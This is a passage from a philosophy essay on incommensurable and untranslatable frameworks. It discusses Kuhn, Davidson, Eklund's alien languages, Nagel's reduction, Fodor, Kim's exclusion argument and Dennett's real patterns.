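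Kuhn also doubted that pointing is enough to teach most scientific terms. Suppose someone shows you the needle of an electrical meter and tells you that electric charge is making it move. You still couldn't recognise charge in a thunderstorm, or rule out a nearby magnet as the cause of the movement. You need more examples, including examples of what charge is not, and some of the laws that connect them.

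In *Translation Failure Between Theories*, Sankey adds that pointing leaves it unclear which kind the speaker has in mind. If I point at a spaniel, I am also pointing at a dog and a mammal. Speakers therefore need descriptions as well, and those descriptions can come from a mistaken theory. Sankey concludes that translation can fail even when reference stays the same. But he agrees with Scheffler's main point, that shared reference is enough for comparison.

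### Phlogiston

The dispute over translation and reference is clearest in the history of chemistry. Many eighteenth-century chemists thought that things burn because they contain a substance called phlogiston, which escapes into the air. On this view, a candle in a closed jar goes out because the air can absorb only so much phlogiston. These chemists thought that metals also contained phlogiston and lost it when heating turned them into a powder called a calx. Heating the calx with charcoal, which they thought was rich in phlogiston, turned it back into metal.

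Joseph Priestley heated the red calx of mercury and obtained mercury and a gas in which things burned unusually well. He reasoned that the calx must have taken phlogiston from the air to become a metal, so he called the gas "dephlogisticated air". He thought it supported burning so well because it had more room for phlogiston. Antoine Lavoisier called the same gas oxygen. He thought that burning things combine with oxygen from the air, that metals are elements, and that a calx is a compound of a metal and oxygen.

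The philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed translating Priestley's phrase "dephlogisticated air" differently on different occasions. When Priestley was talking about the gas in his vessel, the phrase referred to oxygen. When he used it for whatever remains after we remove phlogiston from air, it referred to nothing, because there is no phlogiston. Kitcher's approach explains how Priestley could discover important facts about oxygen while believing a false theory.

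Kuhn agreed that we can often work out what eighteenth-century chemists were referring to, but he denied that preserving reference is enough for translation. Sankey shows what Kitcher's approach leaves out by comparing "dephlogisticated air" with the English word "bank". We translate "bank" into French as *banque* when it means a financial institution and as *rive* when it means the side of a river. Using two translations is fine there because the English word has two unrelated meanings, but Priestley thought he was using "dephlogisticated air" for one substance throughout.

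The difference matters when we try to follow his reasoning. Suppose he argued:

1. The gas in this vessel is dephlogisticated air.
2. Dephlogisticated air readily absorbs phlogiston.
3. So the gas in this vessel readily absorbs phlogiston.

This argument is valid, but its conclusion is false. On Kitcher's approach, the first line becomes "The gas in this vessel is oxygen" and the second becomes "Air without phlogiston readily absorbs phlogiston". The conclusion no longer follows, so a reader of the translation would think that Priestley couldn't reason. Kuhn and Sankey therefore seem right that Kitcher's case-by-case method does not give a full translation, but we can still use it to work out which of Priestley's claims were true.

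Sankey goes further, arguing that "phlogiston" has no translation into the language of Lavoisier's theory because no substance in that theory plays the right role. This is less convincing. Lavoisier's followers denied that burning is the escape of a substance already in the fuel, and they must have been able to describe such a substance to deny that it exists. Sankey counts only a theory's special vocabulary as its language, but chemists also had ordinary words such as "burn", "contain" and "escape".

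Mizrahi, in *Kuhn's Incommensurability Thesis*, questions whether the two theories' concepts exclude each other. Phlogiston chemists struggled to explain why some metals become heavier when they turn into a calx, since the metals were supposed to be losing phlogiston. They could have said that the metal loses phlogiston and gains oxygen. This would have been coherent, but it would have been a third theory, because Lavoisier thought that metals are elements and so contain no phlogiston.

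Mizrahi also argues that a few examples can't show that scientific revolutions in general produce incommensurable theories. William Harvey transformed physiology by arguing that blood circulates, but he and his successors kept looking for the small connections between arteries and veins that earlier doctors had described. Marcello Malpighi eventually saw them in frogs' lungs with a microscope. This is a good objection to a general theory of scientific change, but pluralists need only a single pair of equally good, untranslatable theories.

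### Successors and specialists

Kuhn sometimes sounds like a pluralist about frameworks. He says a system of kinds is neither true nor false, and that some systems suit some purposes better than others. This resembles Carnap's claim that choosing a framework is a practical decision. But Kuhn also thought kind terms carry expectations about how things behave, and those expectations can be wrong. If we classify the sun with Mars and expect the two to move in similar ways, astronomers can show that we have classified them badly.

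Most of Kuhn's examples are theories that replaced one another. He believed that later theories solve more puzzles, although he denied that this brings scientists closer to the truth. Surveyors may still find it convenient to imagine that the heavens turn around the earth, but this doesn't make Ptolemy's account of the planets as good as ours.

The two theories in the phlogiston dispute were once more evenly matched, so it may look like a more promising case. According to *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, Kitcher accepts that neither theory clearly fitted the evidence better at first, but argues that phlogiston theories couldn't account for new findings in the 1780s. Even if the evidence had stayed balanced, it would have shown only that chemists didn't yet know which theory was right. Hasok Chang takes the more ambitious view that scientists often do better to keep rival systems going.

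Kuhn's later work is more useful to pluralists. He compared scientific revolutions to the formation of new species because they usually leave more specialties than there were before. Physical chemistry and molecular biology, for example, formed between older fields and became separate specialties. Each specialty has its own vocabulary, and Kuhn thought no common language could express everything that can be said in even two of these vocabularies. He suspected that this separation helps scientists solve more puzzles than they could with one shared vocabulary. On this view, the frameworks coexist, and nobody expects one to replace the rest.

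But specialists may just be dividing the work between them. In *Structure*, Kuhn described a chemist and a physicist who were asked whether a single atom of helium is a molecule. The chemist said yes, because helium atoms behave like molecules in the theory of gases. The physicist said no, because a helium atom does not produce the pattern of light characteristic of molecules. Both had good reasons, and neither was mistaken about helium. Each could accept everything the other knew about how helium behaves, so they seem to have disagreed only about the word "molecule".

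## Davidson's case against untranslatable schemes, and the replies

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) argued that we could never be in a position to judge that other people's concepts were radically different from ours. He pointed out that Kuhn used modern English to explain how differently Aristotle thought about motion. Similarly, the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf held that the Hopi language contains a metaphysics too alien for English, but used English to give the meanings of Hopi sentences. Davidson took this as a sign that something was wrong with the idea of untranslatable ways of thinking. If he is right, nobody could ever find the untranslatable frameworks that the most ambitious pluralists are looking for.

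### Organising and fitting

Davidson argues against the idea of a *conceptual scheme*, a system of categories that people supposedly impose on the world or on their experience. He identifies a scheme with a set of languages that translate into one another, so English and French speakers can share one. By this standard, the nihilist and the universalist also share a scheme, because each has a counterpart for the other's sentences. Davidson's argument therefore doesn't affect Putnam's three-simples example, but it does threaten anyone who hopes for a deeper difference between frameworks than whether they count three objects or seven. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) argues more generally that there could be alternative schemes even if there are no untranslatable languages.

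He starts with a supposed language of which we can't translate any significant part. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People have different schemes only if they speak languages that don't translate into each other.
2. If we can't translate a supposed language at all, we need some other reason to count it as a language.
3. The reason would have to be that it organises or fits something neutral, either the world or experience.
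4. A language can organise things only if they are already distinct, and then we can translate much of it.
5. A theory that fits all possible experience is simply true.
6. We don't understand what it is for sentences to be true except through translation.
7. So we can't make sense of a language that we can't translate at all.

The *dualism of scheme and content* is Davidson's name for the picture of a language on one side and neutral material on the other. He thought even Quine kept this dualism, since Quine rejected the distinction between analytic and synthetic sentences but still described science as a tool for predicting experience.

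Davidson argues that a language can organise the world only if the world already contains things to sort. If someone asked you to organise a wardrobe, you could arrange the shoes and shirts, but you would be baffled if you had to leave them alone and organise the wardrobe itself. French has no single word for everything that English speakers call a mat, but we can notice this only because both languages let us talk about the same mats. Davidson thinks it makes no difference if we say that languages organise experience instead. We would have to divide experience into events such as stubbing a toe or hearing an oboe, and a language that sorted those would be very like ours.

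Sankey (1990), in *In defence of untranslatability*, objects that Davidson simply assumes we could discover how a language sorts things only by translating it. He also accuses Davidson of confusing what it is to be a language with how we could tell that something is one. We might understand the idea of a language that sorts the world wholly differently even if we had no test for finding one. The complaint is fair, and it resembles the one about Carnap's demand for rules of evidence. But it doesn't remove the difficulty about the wardrobe, because we still need some idea of what the other language is supposed to sort.

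The alternative is that languages fit experience. Davidson thinks a theory that fits all possible evidence is just a true theory, though many false theories fit the evidence collected so far. Sankey replies that a theory could agree with everything anyone could observe and still be false. For example, if Newton was right about absolute space, someone could be wrong about the universe's speed through it without contradicting any possible observation.

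Defenders of schemes could refuse to replace "fits experience" with "is true", and say that we recognise a language by how well its speakers cope with experience. But coping is not enough, since a thermostat copes with changes in temperature and has no language. We would also need to know that the creatures we were studying used their noises to say what would happen, and Davidson would ask how we could know this without translating any of those noises.

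The link between truth and translation comes from Tarski. He required a theory of truth for a language to imply, for each sentence of that language, a statement such as "'La neige est blanche' is true if and only if snow is white". The words after "if and only if" must translate the French sentence. Davidson thought this requirement captures our best understanding of truth, so he saw little hope of explaining what a true but untranslatable theory would be.

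Against this, Sankey imagines a linguist who has learned to speak Alien, a language that doesn't translate into English. Its speakers attach a word, T, to the name of a sentence, and they will assert the result when, and only when, they will assert the sentence itself. English speakers use "is true" in the same way, since anyone who will say "Snow is white" will also say "'Snow is white' is true". The linguist therefore has good reason to think T is the Alien word for "true", although she can't say in English what makes any Alien sentence true. The example is persuasive if someone could learn Alien without translating it, which Davidson would dispute.

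Davidson's view also has an awkward consequence for small failures of translation, which he accepts. Suppose only one sentence of a foreign language has no English translation. Presumably either it or its negation is true, but on his account we don't understand what this means. We could add a word to English that lets us translate the sentence, but as Sankey points out, the sentence had truth conditions before we added the word.

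Goldberg (2012), in *Davidson, Dualism, and Truth*, mentions the further objection that languages might relate to the world in some way other than organising or fitting it. But he thinks Davidson doesn't need the part of the argument this objection targets, because if we could never recognise a scheme that was even partly different from ours, we could never recognise a wholly different one either.

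### Different concepts or different opinions?

Ketches and yawls are two-masted sailing boats that differ in where the smaller mast stands. Suppose a ketch sails past and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, but if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he probably uses the word "yawl" differently from you.

According to Davidson, the sentences people accept always depend both on what they mean and on what they believe. If we start out knowing neither, we can make progress only by assuming that they agree with us about most things. We match each of their sentences with circumstances in which we think it would be true, while allowing for mistakes we can explain. This is the principle of charity, which Hirsch and Warren later used to argue that the nihilist and the universalist speak different languages. Davidson uses it to argue that there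 is a limit to how different two languages could be. If we can understand people only by finding them mostly right, we can't discover that most of their concepts or beliefs are foreign to us.

He adds that we have no general principle for deciding whether smaller differences are differences in concepts or in beliefs. Ptolemy's followers denied that the earth is a planet. We can say that they had a different concept of a planet, or that they had the same one and were wrong about the earth. Davidson infers that partial failures of translation don't give the idea of a conceptual scheme a clear meaning either.

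This goes too far, because a distinction can be real without a sharp line. London is not a village, even though no sharp line separates villages from towns. In Davidson's own example, the friend with good eyesight is using a word differently. Davidson also says that we can be clear about breakdowns in translation "when they are local enough", and in his later work Kuhn claimed only that small groups of connected terms resist translation. Lynch quotes a later passage in which Davidson accepts contrasts between epochs and between cultures, but thinks we can explain them "with sympathy and effort".

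Sankey doubts that charity is suitable for scientific theories, because so many of them have turned out to be badly wrong. A historian who assumed that eighteenth-century chemists were mostly right about phlogiston would misread them. Davidson could answer that they were right about candles, jars and charcoal, and that we rely on this to work out what they were saying about phlogiston. This answer would help pluralists who believe in untranslatable frameworks, because they have to explain how two such frameworks can be about the same thing. A large body of shared beliefs would explain it, but the frameworks would then differ only in part.

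Davidson thought that if we can't make sense of schemes being different, we can't make sense of their being the same either, so he did not conclude that everyone shares a single scheme. Goldberg objects that if all languages translate into one another, then by Davidson's own definition they make up one scheme, which we can contrast with noises that are not language. On Goldberg's reading, Davidson ends up close to Immanuel Kant, who thought that all human beings understand the world through the same basic categories.

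### A chain of translations

Small differences between languages might add up to a complete failure of translation. Davidson considers a case in which Saturnian translates into English, and Plutonian translates into Saturnian, but Plutonian doesn't translate into English. With enough such steps, we could apparently reach a language whose speakers have concepts entirely alien to us.

Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnian was translating Plutonian. If she told us that she was, we would wonder whether we had translated her words correctly.

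This is a weak answer, because we could test her. We could teach her Welsh, ask her to translate a Welsh book into Saturnian, translate her version into English, and compare it with what a Welsh speaker says the book means. If she did well with Welsh and then with Finnish, we would have good reason to believe her about Plutonian.

The chain has a different flaw, which is that it works only for rough or incomplete translations. If a translation must be true in exactly the same circumstances as the original, then every Plutonian sentence has an exact counterpart in Saturnian, which has an exact counterpart in English. Plutonian can be untranslatable into English only if something is lost along the way. The example still suggests that a language could be very remote from ours, and that we could have indirect evidence of it.

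### Learning without translating

We can tell that people have a language before we can translate it. Sankey points out that we can recognise a code before anyone breaks it, and that travellers recognise the local language as a language without understanding a word. But codebreakers expect to find a message that they can put into their own words. Examples like these don't show that we could recognise a language that was impossible to translate.

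Sankey makes more progress by taking up Kuhn's and Feyerabend's point that people can learn a language from scratch, as children do. A learner would still need to be charitable, but she could work out when speakers have good reason to accept a sentence without first translating it into English. Once fluent, she would have excellent evidence that it was a language. She could also say what its speakers believe in their own language, even if she couldn't say it in ours, whereas Davidson doubted that we could say what people believe unless we could translate their words.

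The remaining charge is that Kuhn contradicted himself. Putnam, siding with Davidson here, called it "totally incoherent" to say that Galileo's notions were incommensurable with ours and then describe them at length. Sankey replies that Kuhn and Feyerabend claimed only that the special vocabulary of one theory fails to translate into the special vocabulary of another, not that old theories fail to translate into English as a whole. For example, some physicists before Newton thought that a thrown stone keeps moving because the thrower has given it *impetus*. We can explain this word in English and also argue in English that it can't be defined using only the principles of Newton's mechanics.

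The reply removes the contradiction, but if English speakers can express both theories, English looks like the common language that incommensurable frameworks are supposed to lack. Kuhn could say that nobody can combine the two vocabularies in a single description, because their kinds cut across each other. But an English speaker can use them one at a time and compare the results. The example therefore supports the claim that parts of a language can be untranslatable into each other, but not the claim that a language could be entirely untranslatable into ours.

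### Truths we could never understand

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel accused Davidson of idealism, by which he meant the view that whatever exists must be something we could conceive of. *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward 2009) sets out his objection. Nagel imagines people who have a mental age of nine throughout their lives. They could never grasp some truths that we can. There might also be beings as far above us as we are above them, who understand truths that we could never grasp.

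Edward thinks this doesn't count against Davidson, who denied only that other people could state truths that can't be stated in our language. Edward imagines a child who knows the rules of chess. A player resigns, and the others tell the child that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves. The child understands every word of their explanation but can't follow it and never will. Similarly, superior beings might state truths that can be translated into English, even though no human could understand the translations.

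This clears Davidson of Nagel's charge, but it doesn't show that every truth has an English translation. The child in the chess example has all the concepts and lacks only the ability to put them together. People with a permanent mental age of nine may lack some concepts altogether, and they may not be able to make up for this by combining words they already have. Edward notes that Nagel never discusses Davidson's argument from Tarski, but Nagel's analogy still makes the conclusion of that argument hard to believe.

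Timothy Williamson used a similar example in 1987. In it, superintelligent Martians who speak fluent English tell us that only the more childish parts of their own language have English equivalents. Our evidence that the rest is also a language would be the Martians' testimony.

Mantykoski (2006), in *Untranslatable Languages*, offers two replies on Davidson's behalf. One is that the Martians could coin English words for their concepts, as mathematicians did with "Hausdorff space", which is part of English even if many English speakers could never learn what it means. But if we may add any foreign word to English and call the result a translation, every language is trivially translatable. Sankey had already observed that we could in principle attach one whole language to another.

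Mantykoski's other reply is that if the Martians communicate in a way we could never learn, they are not using a language, and what they convey is neither true nor false. This is hard to accept without an independent reason. Davidson said that it would be unsatisfactory just to stipulate that a language must be translatable into ours.

### Eklund's alien languages

The Martians have concepts that we lack, but their language might still consist of nouns and verbs. Eklund asks whether there could be languages made of entirely different kinds of expression. His book *Alien Structure* (2024) begins with an explorer who returns from a distant planet. The inhabitants have successful science and technology, but their language has no nouns, verbs or adjectives, and nobody can faithfully represent it using the names, predicates and quantifiers of logic. The explorer learned it by living among them.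 She taught some of them our language, and they learned when to utter which sentences. But they found it incredible that the sentences could be true, because they couldn't believe that the world contains objects with properties.

Eklund (2024), in *Three Kinds of Alienness*, calls one language alien relative to another if it has kinds of expression, or ways of combining them, that the other lacks. For example, predicate logic is alien relative to propositional logic, in which single letters stand for whole sentences. In propositional logic, we can write "Every dog barks" as p and "Rex is a dog" as q, but we can't derive "Rex barks" from p and q. Predicate logic adds names, predicates and quantifiers, which let us derive it. A language is *alien*, without qualification, if it is alien relative to all familiar languages, including English and the well-known languages of logic. It is *thoroughly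 alien* if its sentences are built from alien kinds of expression instead of familiar ones.

Eklund's *The metaphysics of talking to aliens* mentions a language invented by the writer Jorge Luis Borges that has no nouns, so its speakers say "it mooned" instead of talking about the moon. The language is strange but need not be alien, since it still has verbs, as ours does. Extraterrestrials or AI systems might have languages that differ more radically. Eklund's *AI and Alien Languages* treats AI systems as potentially very different language users from us.

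Eklund's main argument for alien languages, quoted in Mahant's (2025) review of *Alien Structure*, is that it would be a miracle if all possible languages were among those that we find familiar. This has some force, since human languages developed to suit human needs. But a few resources can sometimes express a great deal without any miracle, as when we write every whole number using just the digits 0 and 1. Eklund also admits that the argument does not immediately show that thoroughly alien languages are possible.

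It is difficult to give an example of an alien language. Suppose every word in a language belongs to the same category, and a sentence is just a string of such words. This sounds alien, but "Socrates Plato" might just mean that Socrates stands in a certain relation to Plato, in which case the language is a familiar one in disguise. Eklund recognises that this *disguise objection* creates a dilemma. If he explains an alien sentence in familiar terms, critics can say that it was never alien. If he explains it in alien terms, they can doubt that it means anything. He rightly replies that this shows only that alien languages are hard to illustrate, not that they are impossible. Mahant adds that if grammar is a poor guide to meaning, creatures could also utter ordinary English sentences and mean something alien by them.

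In *Alien Structure and Themes From Analytic Philosophy*, Eklund suggests that we can construct somewhat alien languages by taking a false theory of how our own words work and imagining words of which it would be true. For example, the logician Gottlob Frege thought that predicates such as "is a horse" refer to things that no name could refer to. Most philosophers think he was wrong about English, but perhaps he was right about some other language. But Eklund points out that the phrase "whatever that predicate refers to" seems to pick out the thing that supposedly no name could refer to, and we could use this phrase for alien expressions too.

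In *Three Kinds of Alienness*, Eklund distinguishes three ways that alien languages, if there are any, may be related to ours. The two kinds of language may compete, so that only one is true or reflects the structure of reality well. Or reality may be rich enough to contain both the objects we talk about and whatever the aliens talk about. Or reality may have no structure of this sort, and be equally open to description in either kind of language. He compares this last possibility with grammatical gender. The word for "bridge" is feminine in German and masculine in Spanish, but no difference between bridges corresponds to this.

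The last possibility is a form of pluralism about frameworks, and it goes further than Hirsch's because it doesn't require the aliens to have a word for "there is". Eklund presents it as an option without arguing that it is correct. The aliens' success with technology doesn't settle the matter, because it would be just as unsurprising if reality contained both kinds of structure.

It is also unclear whether the two languages would be untranslatable in the sense that concerned Davidson. Eklund imagines God using a separate, unstructured sentence for each set of possible circumstances. Every English sentence would have a counterpart in God's language that was true in exactly the same circumstances but had no parts, and so no names or predicates. By Hirsch's standard, God could translate everything we say. An alien language could therefore lack all our categories and still match ours sentence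 by sentence. Davidson's argument would give us no reason to reject such a language, but it and ours would again look like different notations for the same facts.

### Can we borrow the aliens' words?

Richardson (2026) argues in *How to Speak an Alien Language* that there are no alien languages in Eklund's sense, because humans can represent in their own languages anything that any language can represent. Suppose angels use the word "flurg" for something that fits none of our categories. We can introduce a word of our own, F, and stipulate that it refers to whatever "flurg" refers to. We do something similar when we name the unknown man who robbed a shop "Pete the Robber".

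Eklund had anticipated this. He accepts that we can *describe* alien structure but denies that we can *present* it. Presenting it requires sentences whose form matches what they represent. "Socrates is wise" displays an object and a property, but the single letter A would not, even if we used it to mean the same thing. Likewise, F may refer to the same thing as "flurg" without representing it in the way the angels do.

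Richardson replies that the letter A could display the same structure if we let the crossbar stand for Socrates and the rest of the letter for being wise. If what matters is the logical form behind the visible marks, we can stipulate that F has whatever features of the form of "flurg" make it a good match for reality. Richardson admits that this is ambitious and may be impossible in practice, but sees no reason to think it impossible in principle.

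The stipulation about form is much less convincing than the one about reference. We can name a robber without knowing anything else about him because English speakers already know how to use names. But the form of "flurg" consists partly in how it combines with other angelic words and what follows from the resulting sentences. If we don't know this, our stipulation doesn't help us build sentences with F. If we learn it and use F that way, we seem to have adopted part of the angels' language, and Eklund never denied that humans might do that.

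Richardson still thinks we would be missing something, and locates it in our minds. On some theories, to understand an utterance is to know what it means. Someone who knows that F means the same as "flurg" may understand the angels in this indirect way. On other theories, understanding is direct, and a hearer has to entertain the thought itself. Richardson therefore proposes that a language is alien if directly understanding all of it requires cognitive resources that we don't use to directly understand familiar languages, or requires using familiar resources in a fundamentally different way. A language can be alien in this sense whether or not we have the resources. For example, a language that people could directly understand only by forming mental images would be alien if nobody needs such images to understand familiar languages like English.

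Richardson thus combines a claim like Davidson's, that our languages can express whatever others can, with one like Nagel's, that some things may be beyond our understanding. On this view, there could still be facts that no human could think about, because we can't give ourselves a thought just by stipulating that we have it.

The difference between referring to something and understanding it matters to pluralists because a framework includes both words and rules for what counts as evidence. Someone who knows only that F refers to whatever "flurg" refers to can repeat what the angels say, but can't tell when the angels are mistaken or whether their framework is as good as ours.

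## Sciences that describe the same things without reducing to one another

Scientists in different fields use very different vocabularies for the same things. An economist might describe the sale of a house in terms of money and prices, while a physicist could in principle describe it in terms of moving particles. Many philosophers in the mid-twentieth century expected economics to reduce to psychology, psychology to biology, and so on down to physics. If they were right, physics would be the only framework we need, and the others would be convenient abbreviations.

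### Deriving a gas law

The classic account of reduction comes from Ernest Nagel, in *The Structure of Science* (1961). (He is not the Thomas Nagel who criticised Davidson.) His main example is a law about gases. For a fixed amount of gas, pressure multiplied by volume is proportional to absolute temperature:

pV = kT.

Physicists can test this law without assuming anything about molecules. But suppose a gas consists of N tiny molecules of mass m bouncing around a cubic box with sides of length L. A simplified derivation then runs as follows.

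1. A molecule that approaches a wall at speed u bounces back at the same speed, so its momentum changes by 2mu.
2. It returns to that wall after a time of 2L/u. Its average force on the wall is therefore 2mu ÷ (2L/u) = mu²/L.
3. The wall has an area of L², so all the molecules together produce a pressure of Nm⟨u²⟩/V, where ⟨u²⟩ is the average of u².
4. The molecules move equally in all three dimensions, so ⟨u²⟩ is a third of ⟨v²⟩, the average square of their overall speeds. Their total kinetic energy is E = ½Nm⟨v²⟩, so pV = 2E/3.

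This looks like the gas law, but it has no temperature term, and no valid argument from mechanics alone could introduce one. Nagel therefore adds a bridge law, 2E/3 = kT, and the gas law follows. In general, he requires that bridge laws connect the vocabularies of the two sciences (*connectability*) and that the laws of the reduced science follow from the bridge laws and the laws of the other science (*derivability*).

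The bridge law isn't true by definition. People who say their milk is at 10°C aren't talking about molecules, and many know nothing about them. Nagel thought we could treat the bridge law as either a convention or a hypothesis, depending on how we set out the theory. If we can calculate the molecules' energy from other measurements, such as the gas's viscosity, we can test whether it is proportional to temperature. Nagel also wanted independent evidence for the premises, because otherwise anyone could "reduce" a law by assuming something that implies it.

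Critics such as Feyerabend objected that a new theory usually corrects an old one instead of implying it. Real gases, for example, obey pV = kT only approximately. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* points out that Nagel expected a good reduction to correct the reduced science's laws as well as explain them.

### Money has no physical kind

In *Special Sciences* (1974), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that most sciences don't reduce to physics in this way. His example was Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good. If two coins have the same face value but one contains more silver, people hoard that one and spend the other.

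To reduce this law to physics, we would need a bridge law that connects monetary exchanges with some physical kind. But some people have paid with strings of shell beads, others with banknotes, and others by signing cheques. A physical description that covered all of these would be a long list joined by "or", and it would have to include every possible form of money. Such a list is extremely unlikely to pick out a kind that appears in the laws of physics. Many true descriptions don't pick out such a kind. For example, many objects have travelled to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, but no law of nature is about objects that have done so.

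Fodor argues that joining laws together with "or" doesn't always produce another law. Sunlight makes green plants produce carbohydrates, and friction produces heat, but it isn't a further law that sunlight on plants or friction produces carbohydrates or heat. Similarly, each form of money obeys the laws of physics, but joining those laws with "or" need not produce a single law about money.

The argument is compatible with what Fodor calls *token physicalism*. Each particular payment may be a physical event, even though payments as a type don't match any physical type. Fodor also thinks this mismatch explains why the laws of economics and psychology have exceptions while those of basic physics may not. Some of the physical processes that count as payments may not lead to any process that Gresham's law predicts.

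Whether economics is irreducible in principle or only in practice depends on what reduction requires. Fodor says that special sciences exist because of "the way the world is put together", and not because particles are too small to see. But he also concedes that an immortal physicist who had watched every payment could find a physical description that fitted them all. Loewer (2009), in *Why is there anything except physics?*, complains that Fodor wavers between a claim about what we can know and a claim about reality. If reduction has to match economic kinds with physical kinds, economics seems irreducible in principle. If it is enough that a perfect calculator could predict every payment from the positions of the particles, Fodor has given no reason to think reduction is impossible. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, disputes that Fodor's argument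 refutes the claim that physics can explain whatever the special sciences can.

Nancy Cartwright rejects even the assumption that the laws of physics apply to everything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Pluralism* (2021), she thinks that Newton's laws work well for orderly systems, such as those in laboratories, but that extending them to every real system takes faith. Her warning is useful, but our inability to calculate a falling leaf's path is weak evidence that Newton's laws don't apply to it.

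In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992), Jaegwon Kim argues that Fodor's premises count against the special sciences themselves. Jade is two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If we observed a million pieces of green jade and then discovered that all of them were jadeite, we would have no evidence that nephrite is green. "Jade is green" is therefore two laws, and we would have confirmed only one. Kim thinks pain is similar. If pain involves completely different physical mechanisms in humans and Martians, we can't expect what we learn about one to hold for the other. Psychology would then split into a science of human pain, a science of reptile pain and so on, each of which might reduce to the biology of its own species.

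This is a serious objection to a universal science of pain, but it is less persuasive about money. How people use silver coins can be good evidence of how they will use gold ones, because they care about what the coins will buy, and the coins' chemistry matters only insofar as it affects that. Physical variety among a kind's members therefore doesn't settle whether the kind supports predictions about new cases, which has to be checked for each kind.

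### Do higher-level causes do anything?

Kim's better-known objection is that if mental properties don't reduce to physical ones, they never cause anything. Kim (2005) states the main principles in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*. Suppose a thirsty woman reaches for a glass.

1. Her thirst depends wholly on the state of her neurons, but being thirsty is not the same property as being in that neural state.
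2. Suppose that her thirst causes her arm to move.
3. The movement is a physical event, so it has a sufficient physical cause, presumably the state of her neurons. This is the *causal closure* of the physical world.
4. If an event has a sufficient cause, nothing else that happens at the same time also causes it, unless it is like a death in which two assassins fire at once. This is the *exclusion principle*.
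5. Her thirst and her neurons are not like two assassins, because the thirst depends on the neurons.
6. So her thirst does not cause her arm to move after all.

Kim thinks that if thoughts and experiences cause nothing, nobody acts for a reason or learns anything by seeing or remembering it. He used the argument to challenge people who accept physicalism but reject reduction. The same reasoning seems to apply to money, genes and volcanoes. Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, asks whether it would leave all causal power at the level of fundamental physics and make every other apparent cause an illusion.

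The best reply is that being sufficient for an effect isn't the same as causing it. List and Menzies's *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* borrows Stephen Yablo's example of a pigeon trained to peck at all and only red things. When the pigeon pecks at a crimson target, the target's being crimson is sufficient for the peck but doesn't seem to be the cause, because the pigeon would have pecked at a scarlet target too. List and Menzies propose that a cause must make a difference to its effect. In relevantly similar situations, the effect must occur whenever the cause is present and fail to occur whenever it is absent. The target's being red meets both conditions, but its being crimson fails the second.

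List and Menzies apply it to an experiment on monkeys by Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech. A computer program used recordings of a monkey's neurons to predict which of eight targets it would reach for, and was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The recordings were of average firing rates, and many different sequences of firings produce the same average. If the neurons had fired in a slightly different order, the monkey would still have intended to reach for the same piece of fruit, and would still have done so. The intention therefore makes a difference to what the monkey does while the exact sequence of firings doesn't, so in this case the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one. In other cases the exact sequence matters, and List and Menzies argue that both can then be causes, so the exclusion principle is sometimes false.

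Kim could reply that the average firing rate is itself a physical property, so the monkey experiment shows only that a coarse physical description can be better than a fine one. This reply seems right about the experiment, but it is harder to extend to creatures that act on the same intention but have very different brains.

Philosophers also disagree more deeply about what causes are. Kim says he means one event producing another, which he takes to be a stronger relation than making a difference. Beebee is inclined to favor a version of the difference-making reply that the philosopher James Woodward developed. Gebharter (2024), however, argues that the definitions behind this approach exclude mental causes. Woodward's test for a cause is to change one thing while holding others fixed, and it is hard to see how anyone could change a monkey's intention while holding all its neurons fixed.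 List and Menzies have at least shown that Kim's principle isn't obvious, because if causes are difference-makers, someone could record every neuron firing and still miss what the monkey's movement depended on.

### Patterns in a grid

Daniel Dennett's article *Real Patterns* (1991) helps to explain why a coarse description can be good for reasons other than taste. He uses the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of square cells. Each cell is on or off and has eight neighbours. At each step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. All other cells are off at the next step.

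One arrangement of five cells, called a glider, reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps. If a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells is empty except for a glider, we could describe it by listing the state of all million cells. Or, once we have defined "glider", we could give the glider's position and say which of its 16 forms it is in, which takes about 20 binary digits for the position and four for the form. To predict the grid after 400 steps, we can update a million cells 400 times, or we can calculate that the glider will have moved 100 squares along the diagonal, provided it doesn't reach the edge.

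For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every element, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. Whether a pattern exists is therefore an objective matter. This helps answer a claim that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Sober, that choosing between large-scale and small-scale explanations is a matter of taste. Taste may determine how much detail we want without affecting which short descriptions give correct predictions.

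Anyone can derive the glider's motion from the rules, so the glider is reducible in principle. Dennett's account therefore explains why special sciences would be worth having even if a perfect calculator could do without them.

It also allows for more than one pattern in the same data. Real data are noisy, and a simple description that makes some errors may be as good as a more complicated one that makes fewer. Dennett accepted that two people might attribute different beliefs to someone, make different predictions about what she will do, and be equally successful overall. He thought there might be no deeper fact about which beliefs she really had. This is close to pluralism about frameworks, although the two people would still disagree about particular predictions, and at most one of them can be right each time.

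### Fish, onions and other kinds

Pluralists also point to rival classifications within a single science. The philosopher John Dupré calls his view *promiscuous realism*. It is realist because he thinks the similarities between things are real, and promiscuous because he thinks many sets of similarities cut across one another and no single classification is the correct one.

A trout has a more recent common ancestor with a cow than with a shark. Many taxonomists recognise only groups that contain an ancestor and all its descendants, so they can't group trout and sharks together as fish unless they count cows as fish too. But someone who studies how animals breathe or swim under water has good reason to group trout with sharks. Cooks also have their own classifications. Botanists used to put onions and garlic in the lily family and have since moved them to another one, but this gave cooks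 no reason to prepare them differently.

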